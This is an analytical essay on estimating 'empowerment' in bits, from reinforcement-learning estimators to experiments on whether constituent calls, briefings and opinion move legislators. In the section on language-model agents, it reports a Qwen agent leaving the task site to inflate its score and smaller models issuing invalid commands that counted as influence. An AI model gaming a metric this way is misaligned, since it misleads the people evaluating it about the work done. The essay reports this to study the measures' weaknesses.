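Monte Carlo methods, which learn from whole recorded paths, can miss futures that are reachable only by combining parts of different paths. Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach (2023), in *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, compared temporal-difference and Monte Carlo versions of InfoNCE in a small grid world. Only the temporal-difference version joined pieces of Z-shaped paths into routes between starts and goals that no recorded path connected. In another test, where 95% of the recorded paths took a long route and 5% a short one, only the temporal-difference version found the short route. *Closing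 the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) explains that joining paths in this way, called stitching, requires predictions about pairs of states and goals that never occur together in training, and that plain supervised learning is not guaranteed to get these right even with unlimited data.

Working in single steps also avoids one kind of confounding. Suppose every council ignores the first of two votes and obeys the second. Half the residents live in towns that vote yes both times, and half in towns that vote no both times. The first vote then predicts the final decision perfectly, so an estimator that pairs each action with a later state from the same record would assign it a full bit, although it had no effect. Temporal-difference learning would assign it nothing, because the town is in the same state after either vote. The choice of skill would still carry a bit, correctly,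 because a skill includes the second vote.

### Making the skills distinguishable

After estimating where the skills lead, the algorithm adjusts them to make their destinations easier to tell apart. For one state and one skill at a time, it calculates how the information would change if the skill took a slightly different action in that state and every skill then continued as before. It then moves the action in the direction that increases the information. Each adjustment changes where the skill leads, so the prediction and behaviour networks train together, for a million steps.

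The information carried by the final skills is the estimate of potential empowerment. If the predictions were perfect, this would be a lower bound, since better skills might exist. With learned predictions it can also be too high. The search favours actions with distinctive predicted results, and predictions are least reliable for actions that nobody took, so errors can look like influence. Garg and colleagues therefore add a penalty,

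(α/2) × (recorded action − skill's action)²,

which pulls every skill towards what the records show in that state. They usually set α to 0.001.

Like Jung and colleagues, they add a little noise, in this case to the skills' actions, so that almost identical results don't count as distinct. Changing the noise from 0.0001 to 0.1 barely affected the average estimate in a maze. This is reassuring for the ranking of states, but it is puzzling that the number of bits changed so little, since less noise should make nearby futures easier to distinguish. One possible explanation is that the network represents each skill's futures as a bell-shaped distribution of fixed width, which limits how finely it can distinguish them even when the noise is low.

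### Maps judged by eye

Garg and colleagues tested the method on simulated worlds from OGBench, a collection of robot tasks with recorded data. In a maze, estimated empowerment was highest at the two corridor junctions and lower in dead ends and corners. In an arena with a ball, it was highest around the ball, where a simulated ant could dribble, kick or walk away. In a maze with one-way teleporters, it dropped sharply at each entrance, because the agent cannot control which exit it comes out of.

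The true empowerment values in these worlds are unknown, because computing them would mean searching over every possible way of behaving, so Garg and colleagues judged the maps by whether they looked right. The junction and teleporter results are fairly convincing because the expected pattern is obvious in advance. A fourth example, in which estimated empowerment fell when a robot arm lifted a block, is less convincing. They attribute the fall to the gripper having to stay closed to keep control of the block, but a rise would have been just as easy to explain, since an arm holding a block can put it anywhere.

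Garg and colleagues also rewarded new agents for reaching states with high estimated empowerment. These agents learned faster or did better than a standard method in five of nine combinations of task and dataset, and did about equally well in the rest. The size of the reward was chosen separately for each combination, which favours the method a little. This indirect evidence, like the maps, supports the ranking of states rather than the estimated values in bits.

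They also adapted four existing estimators to fixed records, and none produced a comparable map:

- A contrastive estimator found the coarse pattern, but with a lot of noise.
- A second contrastive estimator, which used learned models to generate actions and futures, failed.
- An estimator based on the Donsker–Varadhan bound gave virtually unlimited values.
- A version of DADS, a method for discovering skills, reached its ceiling almost everywhere.

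The first three measure how much one recorded action reveals about the future, so their maps might differ from the new method's even if all were accurate. The failure of DADS is the most instructive for social data. The adapted version ignores the actions, sorts recorded stretches into 15 groups by where each began and ended, and treats the groups as skills. It can find 15 "skills" wherever there are many different outcomes, even if chance produced them all. Applied to towns, it could label each town by what its council decided and then treat that label as what determined the decision.

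### Where stitching breaks down

Joining paths where they cross suits small grids. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, point out that recorded paths almost never cross in larger worlds. Three boxes on a four-by-four board have 560 arrangements, and eight boxes on a five-by-five board have more than a million. A network can still join two paths if it treats similar states as interchangeable, but success then depends on which states it treats as similar.

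Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained agents to carry boxes between adjacent quarters of a board, then tested them on moves to the diagonally opposite quarter. Each half of the journey was familiar, but an agent might leave some boxes in the middle quarter while carrying another one ahead, an arrangement that never occurred in training. Performance fell rapidly as the number of boxes grew, and temporal-difference methods could fail too. Monte Carlo methods managed some stitching in other tests, and using a larger network mattered more than the choice between the two approaches. The advantage that Zheng and colleagues found in a small grid may therefore not carry over to complicated worlds. Similarly, a town that had bought only half of its bus network so far might introduce free fares on that half, a situation that neither set of bus records covers.

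Stitching also can't supply an action that is missing from the records. If no town with a private bus company ever voted to buy it, no recorded fragment leads from private buses to public ones, and the network would have to extrapolate to estimate what such a vote would lead to.

One of Garg and colleagues' datasets contains only short fragments, in which an ant near the ball nearly always dribbles it. The map estimated from these fragments had its usual peak at the ball when α was 0.001, but a hole there when α was 0.01, because the penalty made every skill dribble and so made them all alike. They could recognise the hole as an error because they knew the ball should be a peak. They report that α generally has to lie within a range of about a factor of ten.

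An analyst of a society wouldn't have that knowledge. Suppose that nearly every population on record has tolerated a certain kind of government. A strong penalty would limit every skill to tolerating it too, and the estimate would be near zero even if resistance would have worked. A weak penalty would allow skills that involve resistance, but the estimate would then depend on the network's uncertain prediction of what happens next.

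### Language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) estimates effective empowerment from text. Its method, EELMA, trains one network to score how well a later observation fits the current observation and action, and another to score how well it fits the current observation alone. The average difference between the scores estimates how much information the action adds about the later observation. Each network maximises a contrastive lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound, and some estimates are negative.

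Counting treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states, even though they mean the same thing. EELMA first converts each text into a short list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Song and colleagues tested it on written versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also count outcomes directly. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the counts. After another model had paraphrased the observations, counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 in the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA. This robustness would help with minutes, petitions and news reports, which describe similar events in many different words.

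The counts are not a fully independent check on influence. Each agent pursued a randomly chosen goal that was hidden from the estimator, so an early move can predict a later state partly because the agent keeps pursuing the same goal. The counts come from the same runs and share this flaw, so their agreement with the estimates can't reveal it.

The experiments show that effective empowerment can change substantially while the world's rules stay the same. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut it from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. It also fell relative to the maximum calculated with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm as Song and colleagues added boxes or disks. A fall in a population's effective empowerment could likewise mean that people had become confused about their options, while institutions remained as responsive as before.

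Results on more realistic tasks were mixed. On a copy of the Reddit website, estimated empowerment was 0.71 bits for the older model GPT-4o and 0.39 bits for o3, although o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o completed 14%. GPT-4o took fewer steps when it succeeded. Across 16 combinations of model and website, empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.39 with a reward that gave more credit for quicker successes. Simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, correlated less strongly with reward.

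Two of the failures are relevant to choosing a social outcome to measure. In about 40% of its runs on the Reddit copy, a Qwen model went to outside websites, which raised its score without helping with the task. In a simulated retail customer-service job, smaller models made up invalid commands, and the varied error messages they received counted as influence. Similarly, if rejection letters were the outcome, a citizen who could provoke ten different ones would seem powerful.

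### People with AI assistants

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a similar pair of scores to train an assistant to increase the effect of a simulated person's actions on later states, without giving it the person's goal. The scores come from *contrastive successor representations*, which are lists of numbers trained so that comparing two of them shows how likely one state is to lead to another.

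In a grid world where the assistant could move obstacles out of the way, the method matched an earlier empowerment method with two obstacles and clearly beat it with five, seven or ten. In the cooking game Overcooked, the simulated cook imitated recorded play. The average scores on three kitchen layouts were:

| Layout | Empowering assistant | Assistant that infers goals | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
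| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

Higher scores suggest that the estimate tracks something useful, but not that its magnitude is correct. The method determines empowerment only up to an unknown constant, which doesn't affect the choice of the assistant's best action but would undermine comparisons between countries or decades. The method also requires data on the person's actions, and the assistant learns by trial and error, so fixed records are not enough. The paper proves that, over long horizons, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the reward people achieve. But the proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states, which isn't true of voters' wishes.

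Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, did test an assistant with real people, using a much simpler measure. Let A be the next piece of text a person writes and S the later text. Given what the person has written so far,

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A|S) ≤ H(A).

Effective empowerment over one step is therefore at most the uncertainty about what the person will write next. Ellis and colleagues approximate this uncertainty by surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability a language model gave to the text that actually came next. They trained a coding assistant to complete text while the total surprisal stayed below a threshold, then stop and leave the less predictable decisions to the programmer. The "human" text in the training data was another model's solutions to 4,138 programming problems.

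When that model also simulated the programmer, one version of the assistant led to correct solutions for 17.6% of test problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people try the assistant alongside an untrained one limited to short suggestions, and 78% said they would enjoy using the new assistant more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. But the new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and its suggestions were about half as long, so people may have preferred it because it interrupted them less.

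The bound measures influence poorly. Whatever a programmer types can be recovered from the later text because it becomes part of that text, so H(A|S) is close to zero. The bound then mainly measures how unpredictable the typing is, whether or not it affects what the program does. Counting the clerk's minutes as part of the outcome of a town vote creates the same problem.

When applied to the council's decision instead, the bound holds even with confounders, because it depends only on how people vote. For the towns that vote yes 95% of the time, it limits effective empowerment to 0.286 bits, but it doesn't limit potential empowerment, which is 0.398 bits if councils follow the vote. The bound also requires averaging over many votes, because the surprise at a single yes vote is only 0.074 bits, less than the 0.089 bits of effective empowerment it is supposed to bound.

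### What a society would have to supply

The four methods need different data, and their tests support different claims:

| Work | Quantity estimated | Data required | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Potential empowerment, with 50 skills | Fixed records of states and actions | Maps judged by eye |
| Song and colleagues | Effective empowerment | Text records with varied goals | Comparison with counts in two games |
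| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | Effective empowerment, up to a constant | New trials with the person | Simulated person's score |
| Ellis and colleagues | Upper bound on one-step effective empowerment | Written text | Simulated programmers and 18 people |

The method of Garg and colleagues works with records of unknown origin because a simulator's recorded state is complete, which rules out confounders. In the towns with a large employer, the method would attribute the employer's influence to the voters if the recorded state left out the employer's stance. If the state included the stance, the data would lack overlap, meaning that some combinations of stance and voter action would be missing, and the estimate would depend on the penalty and the network's extrapolation.

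Stitching raises the risk of error from an incomplete state. Suppose that 90% of votes to buy a bus company succeed, and that 90% of votes for free fares succeed in towns that have always owned their buses. The stitched estimate is that 81% of towns with a private company could get free fares by voting for both. But a town that has just bought a bus company may be deep in debt. If only 20% of councils in that position would agree to free fares, the true figure would be 18%.

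The analyst must also record what people do. Ballots are secret, so the recorded action is usually a town's vote total, and phone calls to councillors or private meetings leave few records. In observational data, unlike in a randomised experiment, leaving out actions can raise the estimate. If towns that vote yes also lobby harder, for example, the analyst will attribute the effect of the lobbying to the vote.

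A simulator's rules never change, so it doesn't matter when each fragment of behaviour was recorded. Suppose councils in the 1980s could buy bus companies but never made fares free, and councils in the 2020s make fares free but may no longer buy companies. Stitching together records from both periods would produce a route in which a council buys a bus company and then makes its fares free, which existed in neither period. An analyst looking for a decline in influence would need to fit each period separately anyway, with fewer records for each.

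Those records would also have to cover similar situations many times. Zheng and colleagues' grid world had 125 states and five actions, or 625 combinations. Their method needed about 6,500 recorded steps, roughly ten per combination, to match the accuracy that the Monte Carlo version reached with ten million. The recorded agent moved at random, so it tried every action equally often. A town described by just 20 yes/no facts has more than a million possible states. Ten records for each combination of state and vote would total about 21 million, even if towns voted at random.

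A network can work with fewer cases by treating similar towns as the same, but that brings back the risk of overlooking a difference such as debt. Adding facts about each town reduces confounding and bad joins, but leaves fewer comparable cases and fewer towns that made a different choice in the same circumstances.

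## Field experiments that vary what officials hear from the public

Researchers can't assign votes to whole electorates, but they can choose at random which legislators receive phone calls, survey results or briefings. Because no hidden factor determines who gets the message, the groups are comparable even if researchers haven't recorded everything about them. These experiments measure one link between the public and policy.

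Ordinary records of who contacts whom would be a poor substitute for these experiments. Broockman and Ryan found that citizens prefer to contact legislators of their own party. A legislator who hears from many supporters of a bill therefore probably favoured it already, and contact would predict votes even if it had no effect on them.

### Calls and emails that changed votes

In 2011 a Michigan coalition was campaigning for a bill requiring public schools to adopt an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, built an experiment into the campaign. They grouped the state's 148 legislators by party, chamber and earlier positions on the issue, then randomly assigned each to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm connected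 those who agreed directly to the legislator's office.

Being targeted with constituent calls raised a state legislator's probability of voting for the bill by about 12 percentage points. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, adds that additional calls had no detectable effect, perhaps because state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls is enough. Bergan expects smaller effects on more prominent and partisan issues.

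An earlier experiment by Bergan used emails supporting a smoke-free workplace law in New Hampshire. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) reports that the experiment covered 120 legislators and found a significant effect on two pivotal votes. *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post on the cost-effectiveness of such campaigns, puts the effect at 20 points from about three emails per legislator. Three emails may matter more in New Hampshire than elsewhere, since each legislator there represents only about 3,000 people.

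Samples this small give imprecise estimates. If the four Michigan groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of the 37 legislators who got no calls with the other 111 would have a standard error of nearly 8 points. Bergan and Cole reduce that error by adjusting for party, voting record and other characteristics, but the true effect could still be much smaller or larger than 12 points.

### Telling legislators what their districts think

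Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session and sent district results to a randomly chosen half of the legislature. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with opinion in their districts.

This experiment varied only whether legislators learned their constituents' opinions, not the opinions themselves, so it doesn't identify the channel from public opinion to votes. Suppose that 60% of legislators from supportive districts and 40% from opposed districts vote for a proposal without a report, and that 75% and 25% do so with one. The gap among informed legislators corresponds to 0.19 bits. But random assignment shows only that the reports widened the gap from 20 points to 50. The original 20-point gap might exist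 because supportive districts elect supportive legislators, who would vote the same way if their constituents changed their minds. Separating this selection effect from legislators' response to opinion would require sending some of them false survey results, which would be hard to justify.

Legislators also talk to one another, so a report sent to one may influence another in the control group. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the New Mexico data to include this indirect influence and found a total effect about twice as large as first reported, but that result came from a coding error that treated all legislators as ideologically equally close. In Coppock's 2017 correction, the best estimate of the direct effect on support for the bill was −25 points, with a 95% interval from −62.5 to +17.5, and the interval for the indirect effect also included zero. Coppock concluded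 that the experiment was too small to detect spillovers, so they may still exist. If they do, the control group doesn't show how legislators act when none of them has heard from the public.

### Messages that changed little

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, found no significant effect of lobbyists in any of four experiments across two state legislatures. In three of them, a college lobbyist or the head of a trade association emailed legislators about higher-education funding, and the outcome was whether legislators tweeted their support. Hardly any did, and in the last experiment nobody in either group tweeted.

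Tweets are a crude measure of influence. A count of tweets could easily miss the legislator who replied to a lobbyist, "I am on board", and mentioned talking to the chair of the higher education committee. Camp and colleagues acknowledge that an average effect of zero can also hide influence if a message persuades some legislators and annoys others. The reversed councils pose the same problem, because their opposite responses cancel out in the pooled figures.

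The remaining experiment concerned 16 bills to help veterans. A disabled veteran who campaigned on the issue briefed some legislators in person, and a staff member of the legislature gave others the same information. The experiment measured whether legislators cosponsored the bills, a public sign of support that comes before any vote. The veteran's briefings had no detectable effect, although he was better connected than most citizens. Cosponsorship was higher among legislators the staffer briefed, which Camp and colleagues attribute to a nonpartisan staffer's greater credibility.

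### From percentage points to bits

Camp and colleagues publish the share of cosponsors in each group, which is enough to specify a channel. Legislators cosponsored a bill with probability 0.163 without a briefing and 0.267 after assignment to the staffer. Although this difference is more than 10 percentage points, the channel's capacity is only 0.012 bits.

Even that is probably too high, because two popular bills happened to turn up unusually often in the staffer's briefings. After adjusting for differences between bills, Camp and colleagues estimate the staffer's effect at 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1. The capacities in the table are new calculations from their figures. The adjusted ones add the estimated effect to the same 16.3% rate without a briefing.

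| Who gave the briefing | Share cosponsoring | Unadjusted capacity, bits | Adjusted effect, points | Adjusted capacity, bits (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen advocate | 13.5% | 0.001 | −1.2 | 0.0002 (0 to 0.004) |
| Legislative staffer | 26.7% | 0.012 | +4.0 | 0.002 (0 to 0.011) |

Both ranges start at zero because the data are consistent with no effect. Since capacity can't be negative, sampling error alone would produce an average estimate of about 0.001 bits for the staffer even if the briefings did nothing. The table is therefore good evidence that any average influence on cosponsorship was small, but very little evidence that it was above zero.

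For Michigan, the published 12-point effect is enough to calculate a minimum capacity. The capacity is lowest, at 0.010 bits, when the two rates are equally far from 50%, at 44% and 56%. Most Michigan legislators supported the bill, so 76% without calls and 88% with them would be more realistic, which gives 0.018 bits.

The figures are small because an action provides a full bit of control only if it completely determines the outcome. If an experimenter tossed a coin to decide whether a legislator would get calls, an observer who saw only the legislator's vote could guess the coin toss correctly 56% of the time, compared with 50% without seeing the vote. For small effects, the information also grows roughly with the square of the effect, so a difference of 12 percentage points out of a possible 100 can be only 0.01 bits out of a possible 1. This matters when comparing two decades, because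 halving the public's effect on votes would cut the measured capacity by about three quarters.

### What the Michigan figure leaves out

The estimate of 0.018 bits covers only the choice between calling in favour and staying silent, on one bill in one legislature. No group received calls against the bill. If opposing calls had lowered support to 12 points below the no-call level, constituents could have moved a legislator's probability of support between 64% and 88%, and the capacity would have been 0.059 bits, more than three times as much. Constituents can also visit, protest, donate or campaign for an opponent. Leaving out actions can only lower the measured capacity, so 0.018 bits is a lower bound on what constituents could do, provided the estimated effect is accurate.

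Few people called, which also limits what the result shows. Michigan has about 10 million residents and 110 House districts, so even the target of 65 calls was less than one for every thousand residents of a district. In the experiment, 65 calls had no more effect than 22, but 20,000 might. A legislator might ignore a difference of a few dozen calls but fear losing the next election if a large part of the district called.

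On the other hand, the response might weaken if everyone called. *Writing Your Representatives* cites figures of 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week for members of the US Congress in 2013, where a few more calls would hardly stand out. Camp and colleagues similarly argue that the many influences on a legislator, from party leaders to the press, can't all have large, consistent and independent effects. For example, nine groups couldn't each raise the same legislator's probability of voting yes by 12 points. The Michigan effect may depend on most other groups staying silent.

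Experimenters can get closer to organised action by assigning whole communities to campaigns. Magee describes two such trials, led by Alexander Wagenaar, of campaigns to reduce alcohol sales to young people. In the first, which covered 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, organisers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings over two and a half years and recruited 2,415 residents. Local police, shops and event sponsors changed their practices, and bars and shops became less willing to serve young people. In a later trial in five communities in the Cherokee Nation, successful purchases by young-looking buyers fell by 18 points.

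An 18-point effect corresponds to at least 0.023 bits of information about whether a campaign took place, though five communities are too few for a precise figure. The trials suggest that collective action can change how institutions behave as well as what officials say. But the experimenters assigned a package of paid organisers, meetings and publicity, and the communities did not choose among different goals. The trials therefore show what an organising campaign can achieve for one cause, and do not measure how widely residents could steer their institutions towards other goals.

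Capacity also assumes that people can coordinate on whichever action is best, and getting them to act at all is hard. Magee describes an experiment by the political scientist Hahrie Han in which a health-care group phoned its members to invite them to an event. A standard invitation brought 1.4% of them, and even a more personal one brought only 11.0%. An estimate of what a fully organised public could do is therefore weak evidence of how often the public will be organised.

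### From a changed vote to a changed law

The Michigan experiment measured individual votes, and the bill was never close to failing. The House passed it 88 to 18, according to Talking Points Memo's *Michigan House Passes Anti-Bullying Bill* (2011), and only two senators voted against the final version, according to Michigan Public's *Anti-bullying bill heads to Michigan Governor Snyder* (2011). If the calls had raised support by 12 points across the entire House, the bill would have lost about 13 votes without them and still passed easily.

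The answer therefore depends heavily on the choice of outcome. Suppose a campaign arranges calls to either all 148 legislators or none, the legislators respond independently, and the rates stay at 76% and 88%. The expected number of yes votes is then 112 without the campaign and 130 with it, and random variation would seldom obscure a gap that wide.

| Outcome | Capacity, bits |
|---|---|
| One legislator's vote | 0.018 |
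| The full list of votes | about 0.9 |
| Whether this bill passes | practically 0 |

An analyst who chose the full list of votes as the outcome could report that callers had almost complete control, even though they had no effect on the law. The independence assumption also raises the estimate, because the list would be less informative if legislators copied their party leaders.

In *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, Butler and Miller (2022) note that many studies examine lobbying's effect on individual legislators, but few examine its effect on what finally happens to bills. *Writing Your Representatives* tries to connect the two with a model that combines cautious versions of the Michigan and New Hampshire effects with congressional records of how often a small shift in votes would reverse a result. Its median estimate is that changing one result in Michigan takes 17,000 messages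 (90% interval: 6,200 to 130,000).

Calling each of the 148 legislators 22 times would take 3,256 calls. The median estimate gives those calls a 19% chance of changing a result, but the ends of the interval give 3% and 53%. The model also assumes that each message adds the same amount, whereas the Michigan experiment found no benefit from making more than 22 calls per legislator. The model is a reasonable attempt to rank campaigns by cost, but it is too uncertain to fill in the missing row of a channel.

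Measuring only the final vote can also miss influence on the bill's wording. Earlier in 2011 the Michigan Senate passed a version that was criticised for exempting some behaviour from the definition of bullying. Talking Points Memo describes the exemption as a loophole for "religious belief or moral conviction", and the House version left it out. Bergan and Cole suggest that press attention to the earlier bill may have increased pressure on senators to support the new one. Public criticism may therefore have affected the wording more than the calls affected the votes, but the experiment can't be used to test this because the criticism wasn't randomly assigned.

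### Who is writing, and whether anyone can tell

Some experiments hold the request constant and vary the sender. In one that Magee describes, David Broockman and Daniel Butler emailed state legislators asking for help registering to vote, and signed with either a typically white or a typically Black name. Legislators answered 60.5% of emails from "Jake Mueller" and 55.3% of those from "DeShawn Jackson". In another, Joshua Kalla and Broockman worked with an advocacy group that requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when the request described the visitors as donors instead of constituents.

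The reply rates in the email experiment give a capacity of 0.002 bits, but this measures discrimination, so a legislature that treated everyone equally would score zero. Capacity measures the public's influence only when the actions are things people might want to say or do. If the actions are the identities of the people speaking, a higher capacity may mean that some of those people have less influence than others.

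The same distinction applies to messages written by AI. In 2020, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University co-led an experiment that sent advocacy letters to more than 7,100 state legislators. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, and the researchers used these to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, to write others, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that legislators replied to 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the machine-written ones. A reply therefore gave at most about 0.0005 bits of information about whether a person had written the letter. Models have improved a lot since 2020, so any difference in quality that legislators noticed then has probably shrunk.

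A legislator's reply to a message does not show how the legislator will vote, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether AI-written messages change votes. But if legislators treat fake messages as real, the fakes could weaken the public's influence without making legislators any less willing to listen. Suppose that a call from constituents raises a Michigan legislator's support from 76% to 88%, and that half of the legislators whose constituents stay silent receive convincing fake calls. Average support when constituents stay silent then rises to 82%, and the constituents' capacity falls from 0.018 bits to 0.005. Legislators might instead learn to distrust all such messages, which would reduce real callers' influence too.

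## Natural experiments and statistical records of voting and policy

Experiments with calls and briefings test one link between the public and the law. With opinion surveys and statute books, researchers can compare what people want with what governments do for thousands of policies over decades, but those preferences were not randomly assigned.

The best-known study of such records, Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about whether people favoured a specific change in US federal policy. The outcome was whether the government made that change within four years. Gilens and Page estimated support among people with median incomes and among the "affluent" at the 90th percentile, whose households earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side.

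Each of the three predicts policy on its own. Gilens and Page put all three into one regression, which estimates how policy varies with each factor while the others stay fixed. The coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while that for the affluent fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. In the fitted model, increasing affluent support from 20% to 80% raises the chance of adoption from 18% to 45%. The same increase among average citizens leaves it at about 30%.

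If setting each group's opinion would produce these same rates, the affluent would have a capacity of only about 0.06 bits per policy, and average citizens would have almost none. All three factors together account for only 7% of the variation in outcomes, and changes that 80% of the public wanted happened only 43% of the time.

### Two groups that usually agree

The regression needs cases in which average citizens and the affluent want different things, and such cases are rare. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the two groups took the same side on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies, or 89.6%. The correlation between the two groups' support is 0.94. Gilens and Page estimate it at 0.78 after correcting for survey errors that affect both measures.

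In a hypothetical country, the government always does what most affluent people want, and the middle-income majority agrees with them on 90% of proposals. If each group favours half of all proposals, middle-income opinion has 0.53 bits of mutual information with policy, although its channel capacity to policy is zero. If the government followed middle-income opinion instead, affluent opinion would have the same 0.53 bits. Only the 10% of proposals on which the groups disagree can show which group the government follows.

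The American data contain 185 such disagreements. Branham and colleagues report that the affluent won 98 of them, or 53%, though with so few cases the 95% range is about 46% to 60%. Policies passed 37% of the time when only the affluent were in favour and 26% of the time when only the middle was. These results contradict the statement by Gilens and Page that a majority generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites. But they don't show that the middle has influence, because in 67 of its 87 wins the government made no change, which is the usual outcome.

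Middle-income and affluent people tend to favour the same policies most, even when one group likes a policy much more than the other does. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns found a correlation of 0.68 between the two groups' support for policies on which they differed by more than 10 points. Policy would therefore have ended up in about the same place if officials had followed the middle and ignored the affluent. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens (2015) replied that people can get the policies they want without causing them. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns (2015) answered that the advantage Gilens found for the affluent came from 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes.

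Gilens's distinction is the right one for empowerment, because capacity depends on what would have happened if people had wanted something else. Records in which the groups nearly always want the same thing provide little evidence about that.

Many researchers have tried to get round this by keeping only policies on which the groups' support differs by more than 10 points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this creates *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears or reverses when an analyst combines the parts. A reader gave a simple illustration in the comments on *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), an exchange between Enns and the statistician Andrew Gelman. In this version, officials give both groups equal weight:

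| Policy | Poor in favour | Rich in favour | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across all four policies, adoption rises with support in either group. An analyst who keeps only policies 2 and 3 will conclude that neither group has any influence.

In the real data, Enns found that policies with more support were adopted more often, both among policies the affluent liked more than the poor did and among policies the affluent liked less. Combining the two sets hid this pattern. Enns doesn't conclude that the poor have equal influence, because the data can't separate the influence of the two groups. There is firmer evidence that policy follows the opinion of the public as a whole, even after allowing for interest groups.

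Gelman asked how much this changes the political conclusion, since one inequality remains. At the same level of affluent support, a policy was more likely to pass if the affluent liked it more than the poor did. Enns regards this as a difference in the level of adoption, separate from responsiveness. A channel does not separate the two, since it consists only of the chance of adoption at each combination of opinions. If the pattern were causal, support among the poor would make a policy less likely to pass. Confounding seems more likely, since the kinds of proposal the affluent prefer, such as trade agreements, may also be easier to pass.

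Studies in other countries don't settle whether policy responds mainly to the affluent. Enns notes that researchers who copied the preference-gap method, including Mathisen in Norway and Schakel in the Netherlands, found that it did. But their results may match the American one because they used the same method. Enns also lists studies using other methods in which the answer varied with the issue and the party in power, and policy sometimes most closely followed the preferences of middle-income or even low-income people.

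### Missing proposals and persuaded publics

Pollsters ask about proposals that somebody has already made, which can make the public look more influential than it is. Suppose councils allow a vote on only a quarter of the measures residents might want and drop the rest. Of the measures voted on, they adopt 90% of those that towns support and 20% of those that towns oppose. The voting records give a capacity of 0.398 bits. Across all the measures, adoption is 22.5% with support and 5% without it, and the capacity is only 0.05 bits.

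Gilens and Page reduce this problem by using survey questions, which cover more proposals than Congress seriously considers but still omit ideas that never became public issues. Another reader of the exchange between Gelman and Enns suspects that nothing reaches the agenda without support from some faction of the richest 1%. Selection can also hide voters' influence. Few pollsters ask whether to abolish the fire service, and politicians don't propose it partly because voters would be furious.

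Governments can also influence public opinion. If a government chooses its policies by coin toss and then campaigns for them, so that the majority agrees 85% of the time, opinion and policy have 0.39 bits of mutual information, all of which comes from the government's influence on the public. Measuring opinion before the policy passes doesn't rule this out, because the campaign may have started before the survey.

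Gilens and Page argue that persuasion can't have inflated their estimate for average citizens by much, since that estimate is near zero. It could still have inflated the estimate for the affluent, if they follow politics more closely and politicians persuade them first. Survey answers are also at best a rough stand-in for the public's actions, such as votes, strikes or letters, because people don't usually choose their opinions in order to steer the government.

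### Close elections

A natural experiment avoids some of these problems by using an action that a rule or an accident has set. *Regression discontinuity* relies on a rule with a threshold. In a two-party race, a candidate wins the seat with 50.1% of the vote and loses it with 49.9%, but districts with these two results should otherwise be much alike.

The analyst plots an outcome, such as how the representative later votes, against the Democratic share in each district. One line fits the districts just below 50% and another fits those just above. The effect is the gap between the lines where they meet the threshold c:

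effect = lim (x↓c) E[S | x] − lim (x↑c) E[S | x],

where x is the vote share and E[S | x] is the average outcome at that share. Using only districts very close to 50% makes the two sides more alike but leaves fewer of them. The method assumes that the average outcome would have run smoothly through the threshold if the winner had not changed there.

Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, applied this to the US House of Representatives. Voters *affect* policy if competition for their votes pulls both candidates towards what the district's voters want. They merely *elect* policies if candidates can't credibly promise to moderate their views, so voters can only choose between two fixed positions.

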